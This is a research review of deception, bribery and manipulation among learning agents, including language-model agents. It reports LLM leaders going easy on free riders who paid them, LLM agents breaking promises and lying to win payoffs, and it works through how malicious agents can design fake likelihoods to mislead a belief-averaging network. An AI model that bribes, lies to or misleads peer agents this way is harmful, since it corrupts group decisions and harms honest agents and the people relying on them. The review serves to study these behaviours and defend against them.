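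A spare agent can replace one that withdraws, but it may not help against the constant gift, since a manipulator can send 50 points to the spare agent too. A loss of cooperation does not prove sabotage. Altmann and colleagues found that LIO groups can also stop cooperating when only the scale of the environment's rewards changes.

### Bribes between language-model agents

More recent experiments involve payments between language-model agents. A payment can change what the recipient decides, but it is not peer reward in the sense used so far, because these agents do not update their networks during play.

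In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 public goods games, each with five players and 15 rounds. One player was the leader and could fine the others. In most games, players could send each other points, which counted towards the recipient's final score and came out of the sender's. The leader could receive points from a player and still fine that player.

Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna were lenient towards players who paid them. When told only to maximise their own payoff, they fined free riders an average of 7.7 points, but only 1.8 if the free rider had offered a payment. When told to put the group's earnings first, they fined free riders an average of 2.3 points, or 0.7 if the free rider had offered a payment.

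Baltaji and Varshney then replaced one member with a scripted free rider that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point per round. Group earnings in the Luna games fell by 15% to 19%. The missing contribution accounted for most of this fall, but not for 2 to 9 percentage points of it. When all players could see past contributions, offers and fines, this extra loss grew to between 11 and 17 percentage points. Ordinary members also offered the leader 9 to 16 times as much as they did without this information. They could see that the free rider was paying the leader and that its own fines were small, so observational learning may have helped the bribery spread.

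The experiment can't show how much of the extra loss came from the bribe, because no group had a scripted free rider that paid nothing. The results for Claude Haiku 5.5 suggest that free riding caused some of the loss by itself. Haiku members rarely offered payments, and Haiku leaders generally did not favour those who did, but the free rider still caused an extra loss of 12 to 14 percentage points when the players could see each other's records.

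*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an elected manager had the power to reward workers. For each token the manager spent on a reward, the worker received three. Six older models played the game in groups of five. Only Claude and Qwen made private deals to win votes when the manager's job was unpaid, but every model except GPT-4o did so when the job came with a salary of 5 tokens per round.

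Some of these agents also lied. Before each round they could announce how much they would contribute, and Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises. Seyedin and colleagues counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from the announced amount by more than 5 tokens or 25%. This shows whether a statement was false, but not whether it changed anyone's behaviour or benefited Qwen. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) comes closer to testing for deception because its games have fully specified payoffs, which show who benefits from each broken promise. It found that frontier models readily broke public promises out of self-interest.

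### Exploitation, sabotage or deception?

Exploitation counts as deception only if it relies on a false or misleading signal. Sabotage means harming the group without gaining anything in the game. The table sorts the cases by these definitions.

| Case | Who loses | Type of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts for exploring less (Chelărescu, hypothetical) | Recipients, in environment reward | Exploitation, possibly deception |
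| LIO agent with an ordinary learner (Yang and colleagues) | The ordinary learner | Exploitation |
| Ignoring incoming gifts (Nikkhoo and colleagues) | The partner | Exploitation |
| Constant gift of 50 points (Nikkhoo and colleagues) | Everyone | Sabotage |
| Doing nothing, or minimising one's own reward (Nikkhoo and colleagues) | Everyone, unless there are spare agents | Sabotage |
| Paying the leader (Baltaji and Varshney) | The other members | Exploitation |
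| Broken promises (Seyedin and colleagues) | Anyone who relied on them | Deception if the liar gained, but not through peer reward |

Very little of this is deception in the strict sense. The leaders in Baltaji and Varshney's games knew what rewards they were getting, and the members who lost out did not receive those rewards. The constant gift is misleading, since it rewards agents for nothing, but the manipulator loses its own chance to escape. Chelărescu's review has the same gap, as the five papers in its section on evidence of deception mostly warn that agents could deceive each other, and none tested an agent trained to do so.

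The closest case to deception is the agent that kept pulling the lever after the gifts it received no longer made up for what it lost by pulling. It kept pulling because of what it had learned from earlier rewards, and the giver benefited. But the giver, an LIO agent, had no information that its partner lacked, and the gifts were as large as they appeared to be. A stricter test would use a giver that knows where the apples are and recipients that do not. It would show deception through peer reward if the gifts steered recipients away from the good patches, and the recipients earned less from the environment than similar agents without gifts while the giver earned more.

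## How can a few false signals mislead a whole network?

The manipulators in the previous section changed what other agents were rewarded for. An agent can also change what others believe, for instance by reporting that a fish stock is healthy when it is running out. Agents that believe the report may overfish, even if knowing the truth would have led them to hold back.

### How agents learn by averaging beliefs

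Suppose that a fish stock is either healthy or depleted. Each agent holds a belief, meaning the probability it gives to each of these hypotheses. In every round, it makes an observation of its own, such as the size of its catch, and updates its belief. It then averages the result with its neighbours' updated beliefs. Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate (2014), in *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, analysed a rule of this kind with two steps:

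1. ψ_k(θ) ∝ L_k(x_k | θ) × μ_k(θ)
2. new μ_k(θ) ∝ Π_ℓ ψ_ℓ(θ)^(a_ℓk)

Here μ_k(θ) is agent k's belief in hypothesis θ, and ψ_k(θ) is the updated belief it shares. The likelihood L_k(x_k | θ) is the probability that k would observe x_k if θ were true. The weight a_ℓk is how much k trusts agent ℓ, and the weights k gives to itself and its neighbours add up to 1. The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales its beliefs to add up to 1.

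Each agent first updates its belief using Bayes' rule, then takes a weighted average of the logarithms of its own and its neighbours' beliefs. Suppose an agent starts with even odds and gets a catch that is four times as likely when the stock is depleted as when it is not. Its odds move to 4 to 1 in favour of depletion. If it has one neighbour, still at even odds, and both give equal weight to their own and each other's beliefs, both end up at √4, or 2 to 1.

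An agent on its own gathers evidence at an average rate of D_k per observation. D_k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what it would see under the true hypothesis and under the false one, so it measures how informative the agent's observations are. In a network where information can travel from every agent to every other, Lalitha and colleagues prove that all agents reject the false hypothesis at the same rate,

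Σ_k u_k D_k,

where u_k is agent k's influence. The influences add up to 1, and an agent has a lot of influence if influential agents give it a lot of weight.

Because this rate is a weighted average, agents with poor observations learn faster than they would alone, while the best-informed agent may learn more slowly. In Lalitha and colleagues' clearest example, two agents have to identify one cell of a two-by-two table. One agent's observations reveal only the column and the other's only the row, so neither can find the cell alone, but both find it by sharing beliefs. Both fail when information flows in only one direction.

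Averaging also reduces noise. If ten agents each make an observation that is right 80% of the time, each agent acting alone has a 20% chance of favouring the wrong hypothesis. If they average their beliefs equally, that chance falls to about 0.6%, with a 2.6% chance of a tie. *On the Price of Decentralization in Decentralized Detection* (2024) proves that, with suitable weights, each agent's chance of error can fall at the same exponential rate as that of a central observer with everyone's data.

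### Agents that distort their evidence

Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2021) added malicious agents to this model in *Deception in Social Learning*, which has the same title as Chelărescu's review. The malicious agents average beliefs exactly as the others do, which makes them hard to detect. They cheat only in the first step, where they replace the true likelihood L_k with a fake one, L̂_k.

Deceptive agents want the network to reach the wrong conclusion but do not know which conclusion is wrong. So they have to distort their own evidence, for example by treating a catch that suggests depletion as a sign of health.

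The whole network settles on the false hypothesis if

Σ_honest u_k D_k < Σ_malicious u_k F_k,

where F_k is the average push towards the false hypothesis from one of agent k's distorted observations. In symbols, it is the expected value of log[L̂_k(x | false) / L̂_k(x | true)]. Each side of the inequality multiplies influence by the strength of the evidence. If the honest side is larger, every agent's belief converges to the truth, and if the malicious side is larger, every agent's belief converges to the falsehood.

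Ntemos and colleagues also require every fake likelihood to be at least some small positive number ε, so a malicious agent can exaggerate but can never treat an observation as impossible under either hypothesis.

### Ten agents and one deceiver

If ten agents make observations that are right 80% of the time, each correct observation multiplies an honest agent's odds in favour of the truth by 4, and each wrong one divides them by 4. The average gain in log-odds per observation is therefore D = (0.8 − 0.2) × ln 4 ≈ 0.83.

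One of the ten agents reverses each observation and exaggerates it to odds of 199 to 1, the most that ε = 0.005 allows. Its average push is F = (0.8 − 0.2) × ln 199 ≈ 3.18, almost four times as strong as an honest agent's.

The outcome then depends on the deceiver's influence. In a group of ten agents with equal influence, each has 1/10. In a star network of the same size, the hub agent exchanges beliefs with the other nine, which exchange beliefs only with the hub. If every agent splits its weight equally among itself and its neighbours, each outer agent gives half its weight to the hub, while the hub gives each outer agent only a tenth. The hub's influence is then 10/28 and each outer agent's is 2/28.

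| Position of the deceiver | Its influence | Honest side | Deceiver's side | Network settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.32 | the truth |
| Edge of a star | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.23 | the truth |
| Hub of a star | 0.36 | 0.53 | 1.13 | the falsehood |

A single deceiver at the hub is enough to mislead the group, but if all agents had equal influence, it would take three. Two would fall just short, at 0.64 to 0.67.

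A deceiver with average influence can also mislead the network by exaggerating more. Nine honest agents with evidence of 4 to 1 each can offset a tenth agent that claims up to 4⁹ to 1, or about 262,000 to 1. A deceiver that claims more than that prevails, unless the agents use an averaging rule that limits extreme reports.

Ntemos and colleagues' simulations of 15 agents, four of them malicious, show the same pattern (with ε = 0.005). When observations were right 80% of the time, the malicious agents misled a randomly connected network. At 90%, that network learned the truth, but a star network with a malicious hub still did not. By the inequality, malicious agents need about 21% of the total influence to mislead the network at 80% accuracy and 29% at 90%. Four of 15 agents would have 27% if influence were equal.

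### What the attacker needs to know

Ntemos and colleagues derive a strategy for attackers that know nothing about the network, which is to reverse and exaggerate every observation, but it can backfire. Suppose that a large catch has a probability of 80% if the fish stock is healthy and 55% if it is depleted. The attacker presents large catches as strong evidence of depletion and small catches as equally strong evidence of health. Because most catches are large in either case, the attacker pushes the network towards believing the stock is depleted, even when that is true. In a simulation with these probabilities, the attack worked under only one of the two hypotheses.

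An attacker can avoid this by giving small catches more weight. Let a large catch push the log-odds by c towards depletion, and a small catch push them by 2c towards health. The average push is then:

- if the stock is healthy, 0.8c − 0.2 × 2c = 0.4c towards depletion
- if the stock is depleted, 0.45 × 2c − 0.55c = 0.35c towards health

Both pushes are in the wrong direction. To choose a large enough c, the attacker must know its own influence and the size of the honest side of the inequality under each hypothesis. Ntemos and colleagues prove that a single attacker with this knowledge can always mislead the network, whichever hypothesis is true, if ε is small enough. But the attacker's own observations must be informative, because otherwise it cannot tell which direction is wrong.

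The guarantee holds even for an attacker with very little influence, but such an attacker would have to make extreme claims round after round. The honest agents in the model never become suspicious or change whom they trust. Randomly chosen fake likelihoods did not mislead the network in any simulation, so a faulty agent is less dangerous than one that designs its fake likelihoods.

### How honest copying can lock in an error

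When honest agents share beliefs, early false signals do not matter in the long run because new observations keep coming in. But they can have a permanent effect when agents see only what others chose. In a model from two 1992 papers, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani and colleagues, agents choose between two options one after another. Each agent sees all earlier choices and has a private signal that is right with probability p.

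The first two agents follow their own signals. If they choose the same option, the third agent has two signals' worth of evidence for it and at most one against, so it copies them whatever its own signal is. Its choice then reveals nothing about its signal, and every later agent is in the same position, as *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) explains. *Steering the Herd* (2025) describes this situation, called an information cascade, as the point at which society stops learning from agents' private information.

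A cascade begins as soon as one option is two choices ahead. The formula for the chance of a wrong cascade in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) simplifies to

(1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²].

With p = 0.8, the chance of a wrong cascade is about 6%, even when every agent is honest and reasons correctly. If the first agent is a deceiver that deliberately chooses the wrong option, and the others take it to be honest, the chance rises to about 25%. If the first two agents are both deceivers, a wrong cascade is certain, however many honest agents follow.

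Language-model agents also tend to follow early choices. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents recommend songs from a list of 48 after reading the lyrics of four. Some agents chose independently, while others could see how many recommendations each song already had. The study covered 13 models and used eight separate populations of 720 agents for each way of showing the counts. It did not include any deceivers.

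When the most recommended songs were at the top of the list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for every model. In a similar experiment with people, popularity moved closer to independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups, but among the language models the average change was close to zero when the list was in order of popularity. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison is loose because the people listened to different songs and downloaded the ones they liked. The outcome measured was also departure from independent taste, rather than accuracy or cooperation.

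### False testimony among language models

Several recent experiments measured accuracy when peers gave false information. The simplest, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), tested four small open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. Models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time when three peers were right and three were wrong, and 62.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer.

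Unanimous correct peers helped less, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. This may be partly because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. Reasons might also have helped models understand their mistakes, but the peers gave none. Models varied widely. When peers were unanimously wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers, while Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4%.

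A single liar can do as much damage when it holds important evidence. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents work out where an object ended up after several moves. No agent saw every move, but together they had enough information. Exactly two agents saw the last move, and in half the runs one of them gave a false account.

Each group consisted of five copies of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Grok 4.5, and each model played 120 stories both with and without a deceiver. When all agents were honest, at least three of the four agents other than the designated witness found the right place in 72.5% of runs. With one deceiver, this fell to 14.2%. About half of the failures ended in a majority for the false location, and half ended without agreement. The deceiver was one of only two agents that witnessed the move that mattered.

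In a further test with GPT-5.5, a false statement misled the other agents even though the witness left before the discussion began. They found the right place in 93 of 120 stories when the witness had given no useful testimony, but in only 37 when it had made a false statement.

In the belief-averaging model, a single false report would eventually fade, because it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds while honest evidence keeps growing. But Yan and colleagues' agents received no new observations, so they could only discuss and repeat what they already had. The false account also travelled further. By the last round, it was an average of 2.66 steps from its source among agents relying only on it, while the true account was 1.33 steps from its source among agents relying only on that one. An agent that hears the same claim from several others may count it several times, even though they all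 got it from one liar.

Malicious agents can also prevent a group from reaching any conclusion. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked language-model agents to agree on a number when the agents had no stake in which number they chose. Even groups with no malicious agents often failed. Adding a few malicious agents made agreement rarer, mostly by stalling it rather than by steering the group to a different number.

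### Misleading agents at the hubs

In the belief-averaging model, a deceiver does the most damage at a hub. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found that hubs matter even when no agent lies. Seven agents judged whether news claims were true. In a star network, the hub's decision was right 66% to 69% of the time, depending on the language model, when it relied entirely on the other agents, and 80% to 82% of the time when it gave its own judgement most of the weight.

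In networks without a hub, GPT-4o agents took 3.4 rounds to agree when every agent was connected to every other, compared with 5.1 rounds in a ring where each had two neighbours. Accuracy was also higher in the fully connected network, at 85% compared with 79%. But Han and colleagues warn that dense connections make a group more likely to become confident in a wrong answer.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of position on a much larger scale. Pairs of agents tried to choose the same word from two options. The agents followed tables of choice probabilities taken from four language models, which made it possible to simulate 10,000 agents. All began by using one word, except a committed minority that always used the other. The table shows the median share of committed agents needed to convert the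 population in at least half of the runs.

| Where the committed agents were | Network with large hubs | Network with more equal connections |
|---|---|---|
| At the best-connected positions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| At random positions | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| At the least-connected positions | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the network with large hubs, random placement required about six times as many committed agents as placement at the hubs. These results measure coordination, not accuracy, because neither word is correct. The committed agents keep using one word but do not lie, so the experiment shows the effect of position without showing how much deception would add.

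### False promises and cooperation

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) measured cooperation among four copies of Gemma 3 12B over 30 rounds of a simplified version of the game Cleanup. In each round, each agent either harvested or cleaned. The harvesters shared the apples equally, and at least two agents had to clean to keep the waste from growing.

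Three of the agents had prompts telling them to be benevolent. The fourth had a prompt either to maximise its own payoff or to deceive the others for its own benefit. Only some groups could exchange public messages. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Fourth agent | Messages | Its payoff | Each benevolent agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | No | 4.03 | 1.72 | 9.19 |
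| Self-interested | Yes | 1.50 | 2.39 | 8.67 |
| Deceptive | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Deceptive | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |

Messages protected the benevolent agents from a merely self-interested partner, but nearly doubled the payoff of a deceptive one. Across the groups with one deceptive agent, that agent promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, and the others cleaned more often than they did without messages, which makes this deception in the strict sense.

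Collective return was highest when the group included a deceiver that could send messages. Groups without one tended to clean too much and leave apples unpicked, so the deceiver's harvesting raised the total. The other three agents received less reward, a harm that collective return would again have hidden.

The lies may not account for the whole gain. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test a group in which the deceptive agent stayed silent while the others talked. The benevolent agents could also see what each agent had done in earlier rounds, so they had evidence that the promises were false. But they could not keep a cheat away from the apples, and if they stopped cleaning, they would lose their own harvest too. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an agent can stop cooperating with a partner that lies to it. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues simulated selection among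 the three types of agent with that game's payoffs, the deceptive type died out if the agents could exchange messages.

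## How much deception can social learning bear before learning alone is better?

Social learning can be worthwhile even among deceivers, as long as an agent gains more from copying honest agents than it loses from copying dishonest ones. Finding how much deception is too much requires comparing the agent's earnings with what it would have earned by learning alone. The anthropologist Alan Rogers made this comparison for a population without deceivers and found that copying can still fail to help the group.

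### Why free copying may not help

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined a species in a changing world. Some members learn for themselves which behaviour suits the world's current state, while others copy a random member of the previous generation. In a simplified version, the right behaviour earns a benefit b and the wrong one earns nothing. Learning alone always finds the right behaviour but lowers the benefit by c, to b − c. Copying avoids this loss, but it fails if the copied agent was wrong or if the world has changed since the previous generation, which it does with probability u.

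If a share q of the previous generation behaved correctly, a copier earns on average

(1 − u) × q × b.

Let b = 10, c = 3 and u = 0.1. An agent that learns alone earns 7. When copiers are rare, nearly everyone has learned alone, so q is close to 1 and a copier earns about 9. Rogers assumed that the more successful way of learning spreads, so copiers become more common.

As they do, they increasingly copy each other, and fewer agents notice when the world changes. Let p be the share of copiers. The agents that behave correctly are the solo learners plus the copiers that copied a correct agent in an unchanged world, so q = (1 − p) + p(1 − u)q. Solving for q gives

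q = (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

| Share of copiers | A copier earns | A solo learner earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 74% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

Copiers spread while they earn more than 7 and decline when they earn less, so the population settles at 74% copiers. Everyone then earns 7, the same as if nobody could copy. This result, known as Rogers's paradox, also holds for other numbers, as long as copiers and solo learners coexist. A solo learner earns b − c whatever the others do, so when the two types earn the same, the average is also b − c.

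Copying can help the population in this model. When half the agents copy, the average is 7.6, close to the highest possible. But each solo learner can do better by switching to copying, and agents keep switching until the gain disappears. A developer that controlled all the agents could preserve the gain by keeping half of them learning alone, but separate owners would each have a reason to let their own agent copy.

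Copying can leave a population worse off than if everyone learned alone. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) simulated 6,400 agents on a grid. When agents copied their neighbours and had offspring that settled nearby, copying could spread even though it lowered average fitness below that of solo learners. Under other conditions, copying raised average fitness.

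### Adding deceivers

Rogers's model has no deceivers, so the calculations here, which add them, are an illustration and not a published result. Suppose a share d of the agents that others copy display the wrong behaviour. Because d is a share of the agents copied, not of the population, a few deceivers that attract many copiers raise d by more than their share of the population.

When copiers are rare, the honest agents around them have nearly all learned alone. Copying then succeeds if the world has not changed and the copied agent is honest, so it pays only while

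(1 − u)(1 − d) > 1 − c/b.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.7 and the limit is d ≈ 22%. Rogers's condition for copying to spread has the same form, with a loss from copying in place of d. When copiers are rare, copying from a group with 10% deceivers is like losing a tenth of the benefit of each successful copy.

The limit is lower if deception does active harm. A copier that eats a poisonous mushroom is worse off than one that finds no food. If being deceived costs a full b, the condition becomes

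(1 − u)(1 − d) − d > 1 − c/b,

and the limit falls to about 10.5%. This assumes that the deceiver can always find something harmful to show, even after the world has changed. If its information is as out of date as everyone else's, a change in the world can make the harmful behaviour harmless. With Rogers's payoffs, in which outdated information is worth nothing on average, the limit is then about 11%.

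Deceivers don't lower the honest agents' long-run average payoff, because copying doesn't raise it even without them. Suppose that deceivers make up 10% of those copied, and that being deceived earns nothing but does no further harm. The share of copiers among the honest agents then settles at 45% instead of 74%, but these agents still earn 7 on average.

Deceivers can do damage before the population adjusts. If they appear when 74% of the honest agents are copiers, and no honest agent changes how it learns, a copier's payoff falls from 7 to about 5.3. Agents that cannot tell why their rewards have dropped, or whose developers have fixed how they learn, could stay at that level for a long time.

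The limit can also be high because learning alone is a poor alternative. If an agent loses 5 instead of 3 by learning alone, copying is better with up to 44% deceivers instead of 22%, even though copying itself has not improved.

### Copying first and checking afterwards

Rogers noted that his model did not let agents favor successful agents when copying, improve on what they copied, or choose how to learn based on the quality of the information available. According to Kameda and Nakanishi's *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, Boyd and Richerson concluded in 1995 that the paradox holds as long as the only benefit of copying is to spare the copier the effort of learning alone. Copying can raise average fitness only if it makes learning alone easier or more accurate, a condition that Deffner and McElreath (2022) restate in *When does selection favor learning from the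 old?*. They found that dividing the population into age groups did not resolve the paradox.

One solution is to copy first and learn alone only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, found that this strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats learning alone. *Model 18*, an online tutorial, reproduces the result with 10,000 simulated agents that find the right behaviour only half the time when they learn alone. When the agents could only copy or learn alone, about 80% became copiers, and agents did no better on average than solo learners. When the combined strategy was added, agents using it almost completely replaced both other types.

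Checking works because it removes the cause of the paradox. If learning alone is reliable, an agent that checks ends up with the right behaviour even when copying fails. Other agents therefore do as well copying it as copying a solo learner, and the information does not get worse as checking spreads.

The checks in these models cost nothing, which is unrealistic. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, analysed a similar strategy with a fixed cost K for the ability to learn from others. If K is instead the cost of a check, and learning alone always works, their condition can be adapted to include deceivers. Copying and checking beats learning alone when

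(1 − u)(1 − d) × c > K.

The left-hand side is the learning cost an agent expects to save. With the earlier numbers and a check that costs 0.5, the limit rises from 22% to 81% deceivers. If everyone checks and a fifth of those copied are deceivers, each honest agent earns about 8.7, compared with 7 for learning alone. If a check costs more than 2.1, the limit falls below 22%, so copying without checking would be better.

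These figures assume that the check is perfect and happens before any harm. But deceivers have good reason to prepare demonstrations that will pass. If a check costs 1 and half of the false demonstrations pass it, the limit falls from 63% to 27%. An agent may also discover a deception only by acting on it, as with the poisonous mushroom, and then it suffers the harm and still has to learn alone. The table shows the limits for b = 10, c = 3 and u = 0.1.

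| How the agent copies | Harm from being deceived | Copying pays up to |
|---|---|---|
| Without checking | None beyond the lost benefit | 22% deceivers |
| Without checking | 10 points | 10.5% |
| With a perfect check costing 0.5 | Avoided | 81% |
| With a perfect check costing 1 | Avoided | 63% |
| With a check costing 1 that half the deceptions pass | None beyond the lost benefit | 27% |
| Finds out by acting, at no other cost | 10 points | 21% |

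Agents can also free-ride on other agents' checks. With no deceivers and a check that costs 1, agents earn 8.7 each if everyone checks, but an agent that copies without checking earns 9. Such copiers would spread to about a third of the population, and everyone would then earn about 8.6. That is still well above 7, so some free-riding on checks does not bring the paradox back.

Another solution is to learn alone first and copy only if that fails, which Rendell and colleagues call conditional social learning. This saves no learning effort, but it gives the agent a second chance. If the agent knows that its own answer is wrong and a false demonstration does no further harm, it loses nothing by copying, however many deceivers there are. If a deceived agent loses a full b and learning alone succeeds two-thirds of the time, copying is worthwhile with up to 37.5% deceivers. In the simulations,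 both this strategy and copying with a check could raise the average, though pure copying beat both under some conditions.

People who can switch between searching and copying seem to benefit. In an experiment by Kameda and Nakanishi, 300 students guessed which of two nests a rabbit was in over 60 rounds. The rabbit moved in 20% of rounds, and a correct guess earned 30 yen. Some students worked alone, while others could see three group members' guesses from the previous round. Some also had to pay 15 yen each time they used a search machine, which gave an unreliable clue to the rabbit's location.

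Students who could see others' guesses earned more on average, but they were not more accurate overall. When the machine cost money, fewer of them used it, so the benefit in that case seems to have come from saving search costs without losing much accuracy. The students never learned where the rabbit had been, so they could not check a guess in the way the models assume. They also had no reason to mislead each other, since one student's correct guess did not reduce another's earnings.

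### People and AI systems that learn from each other

A language model learns from what people write, and people then learn from the model. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 people who could learn alone or from an AI system that reflected the population's average knowledge. Learning from the AI carried no penalty. The share of people whose behaviour suited their environment settled at about 58%, the same as when everyone learned alone.

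Collins and colleagues then tested two ways to use the AI more carefully. In one, people could not use the AI when they could expect to do better by learning alone. This greatly reduced their reliance on it but left the average unchanged. In the other, people looked at the AI's answer and learned alone if it was wrong. This raised the average, though by less when the world changed very quickly. A general warning about a source may be less useful than checking its answers, because the warning does not show which answers are wrong.

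The closest case to a misleading demonstrator was an AI that learned from others but also learned badly on its own. When learning on its own took few resources, the AI did it often, which lowered the population's average unless people checked its answers. A deceiver could choose errors that are harder to detect than this AI's unintentional ones.

Checking also depends on people still being able to learn alone. In another version, each time a person learned from the AI, their chance of success when learning alone fell by a tenth. After ten uses, it would be about 35% of its original level. The population's average was lower than when people checked without losing skill. When people could also learn from each other, which carried a larger penalty but no loss of skill, they shifted away from the AI and the average stayed high.

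*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulation to three AI systems. One reflected people who had learned alone, another those who had learned from others, and the third everyone. When people who did not learn alone picked a person or an AI at random to learn from, the average was again about 58%. A program that tracked how well each source performed and told each person how to learn and from whom raised the average to 93%, even though people could learn only from others nearby and one AI was always unavailable.

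Knowing about sources in advance helped a great deal here, perhaps because the program tracked individual people as well as AI systems. But this knowledge depends on accurate records of the sources' performance. Neither simulation includes a source that lies, and a deceiver that could falsify its record might attract more learners than it would if they chose sources at random.

What agents copy also seems to matter. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) simulated populations of 200 agents that differed in how much they could represent about their environment. Social learning spread most readily at intermediate capacities and in more complex environments. In some settings, copying another agent's beliefs was worse than learning alone, even without deceivers.

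### What a shared resource would add

These models cover information that is useful to whoever has it. McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012), in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, explicitly assume that an agent's payoff does not depend on how many others choose the same behaviour. Rogers assumed the same and warned that his model was "probably a poor guide" to how social behaviour evolves.

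The model still has some free-riding, because copiers leave the work of learning to others. Kameda and Nakanishi compare the resulting pool of knowledge to a public good. But this is not a social dilemma like Harvest, because agents in Rogers's model earn 7 in the mixed population that selfish choices produce, the same as they would if they all did their share of the learning.

Agents would have a reason to deceive if they shared a resource. Suppose an agent spends 3 points to find a patch with 10 fish, each worth 1 point. If it fishes alone, it nets 7 points. If another agent copies it and they split the fish, the finder nets 2 and the copier gets 5, so the finder gains 5 points by sending the copier to an empty patch instead. In Rogers's model, the finder would earn 7 either way, so the number of deceivers has to be assumed. With a shared resource, that number should depend on how much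 agents gain by deceiving, and would probably rise as fish became scarce.

Learning alone would also stop being a fixed standard of comparison, because if false reports lead copiers to overfish, solo learners on the same lake catch less too. The copiers might still earn as much as those solo learners while both did worse than a separate group in which everyone learned alone, so an experiment would have to include such a group. The rate at which the world changes, u, would also vary, because overfishing would make information about the lake go out of date sooner.

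True information can harm the group. An honest report of the last healthy patch may lead everyone to strip it, while a false report that the patch is empty may save it. Copying could therefore stop benefiting an individual at one share of deceivers and start reducing the group's catch at another, so a model would have to calculate both thresholds.

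## Which defences work, and how much speed do they cost?

A defence against deception has to leave honest agents able to learn from one another. An agent that ignores its neighbours can't be misled by them, but it has to learn alone. Lupu and Precup's zero-sum rule, for example, penalises bribery by subtracting each gift from the giver's reward, but this also taught their agents to stop giving.

### Inequity aversion

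Hughes and colleagues changed what each agent learns from, so that it loses reward when it gets ahead of the others or falls behind them. In a group of N, agent i learns from

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ_j max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ_j max(e_i − e_j, 0),

where r_i is its environment reward and e_i is a running total of its rewards in which older ones count for less. The running total is needed because agents rarely eat in the same step. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy, and β sets the penalty for being ahead, which they liken to guilt.

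Guilt worked well in Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two of them cleaned consistently and the collective return was large. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Envy helped much more there, even when only one agent in five had it, because an agent that fell behind fined the ones that were overharvesting. But each fine reduced the group's reward by the equivalent of 51 apples, and the total losses were large. Envy did not help in Cleanup, since fines don't make cleaning more attractive.

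Both penalties come soon after the overharvesting that causes them, because an agent that overharvests gets ahead at once, long before the apples run out. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that inequity aversion helps partly by making learning easier, though they did not count the episodes needed to reach a fixed return.

Hughes and colleagues call their guilt agents "quite exploitable", because cooperation required nearly the whole group to have the guilt penalty. An agent's penalty depends only on its lead over agents with fewer apples. Suppose that agent A has 10 apples, a cleaner has none, and a free-rider without the penalty has 20. A's penalty is β/2 × 10 = 5β, all from its lead over the cleaner. A can reduce it by cleaning or by eating less, and either leaves more apples for the free-rider.

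Guilt agents also gave apples to partners that had done nothing for them. In a two-player test, one agent started with all the apples and could press a button that sent the uneaten ones to the other. Guilt agents could only lose apples by pressing it, but they pressed it significantly more often than ordinary agents, which did not press it.

If the free-rider could falsely claim to have no apples, A's penalty would double to 10β. The claim would also protect the free-rider from envious agents, which fine those that appear to be ahead. The agents could not lie in the experiment because they read each other's running totals directly.

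The weights also have to suit the game. Altmann and colleagues used the values that had worked best for Hughes and colleagues, α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, and the agents failed to cooperate. With these weights, defecting against a cooperator is worth 0 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.15, which is still better than the −1 for mutual cooperation. The guilt weight would have to be above one third to remove this temptation. Cooperating with a defector is worth −3 − 5 × 3 = −18, so the strong envy makes cooperating first much riskier.

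### Tokens that the recipient can reject

In most gifting schemes, the recipient cannot respond to a gift. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) added a reply in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Their method, MATE, uses tokens of a fixed value x, normally 1 point, and has two phases.
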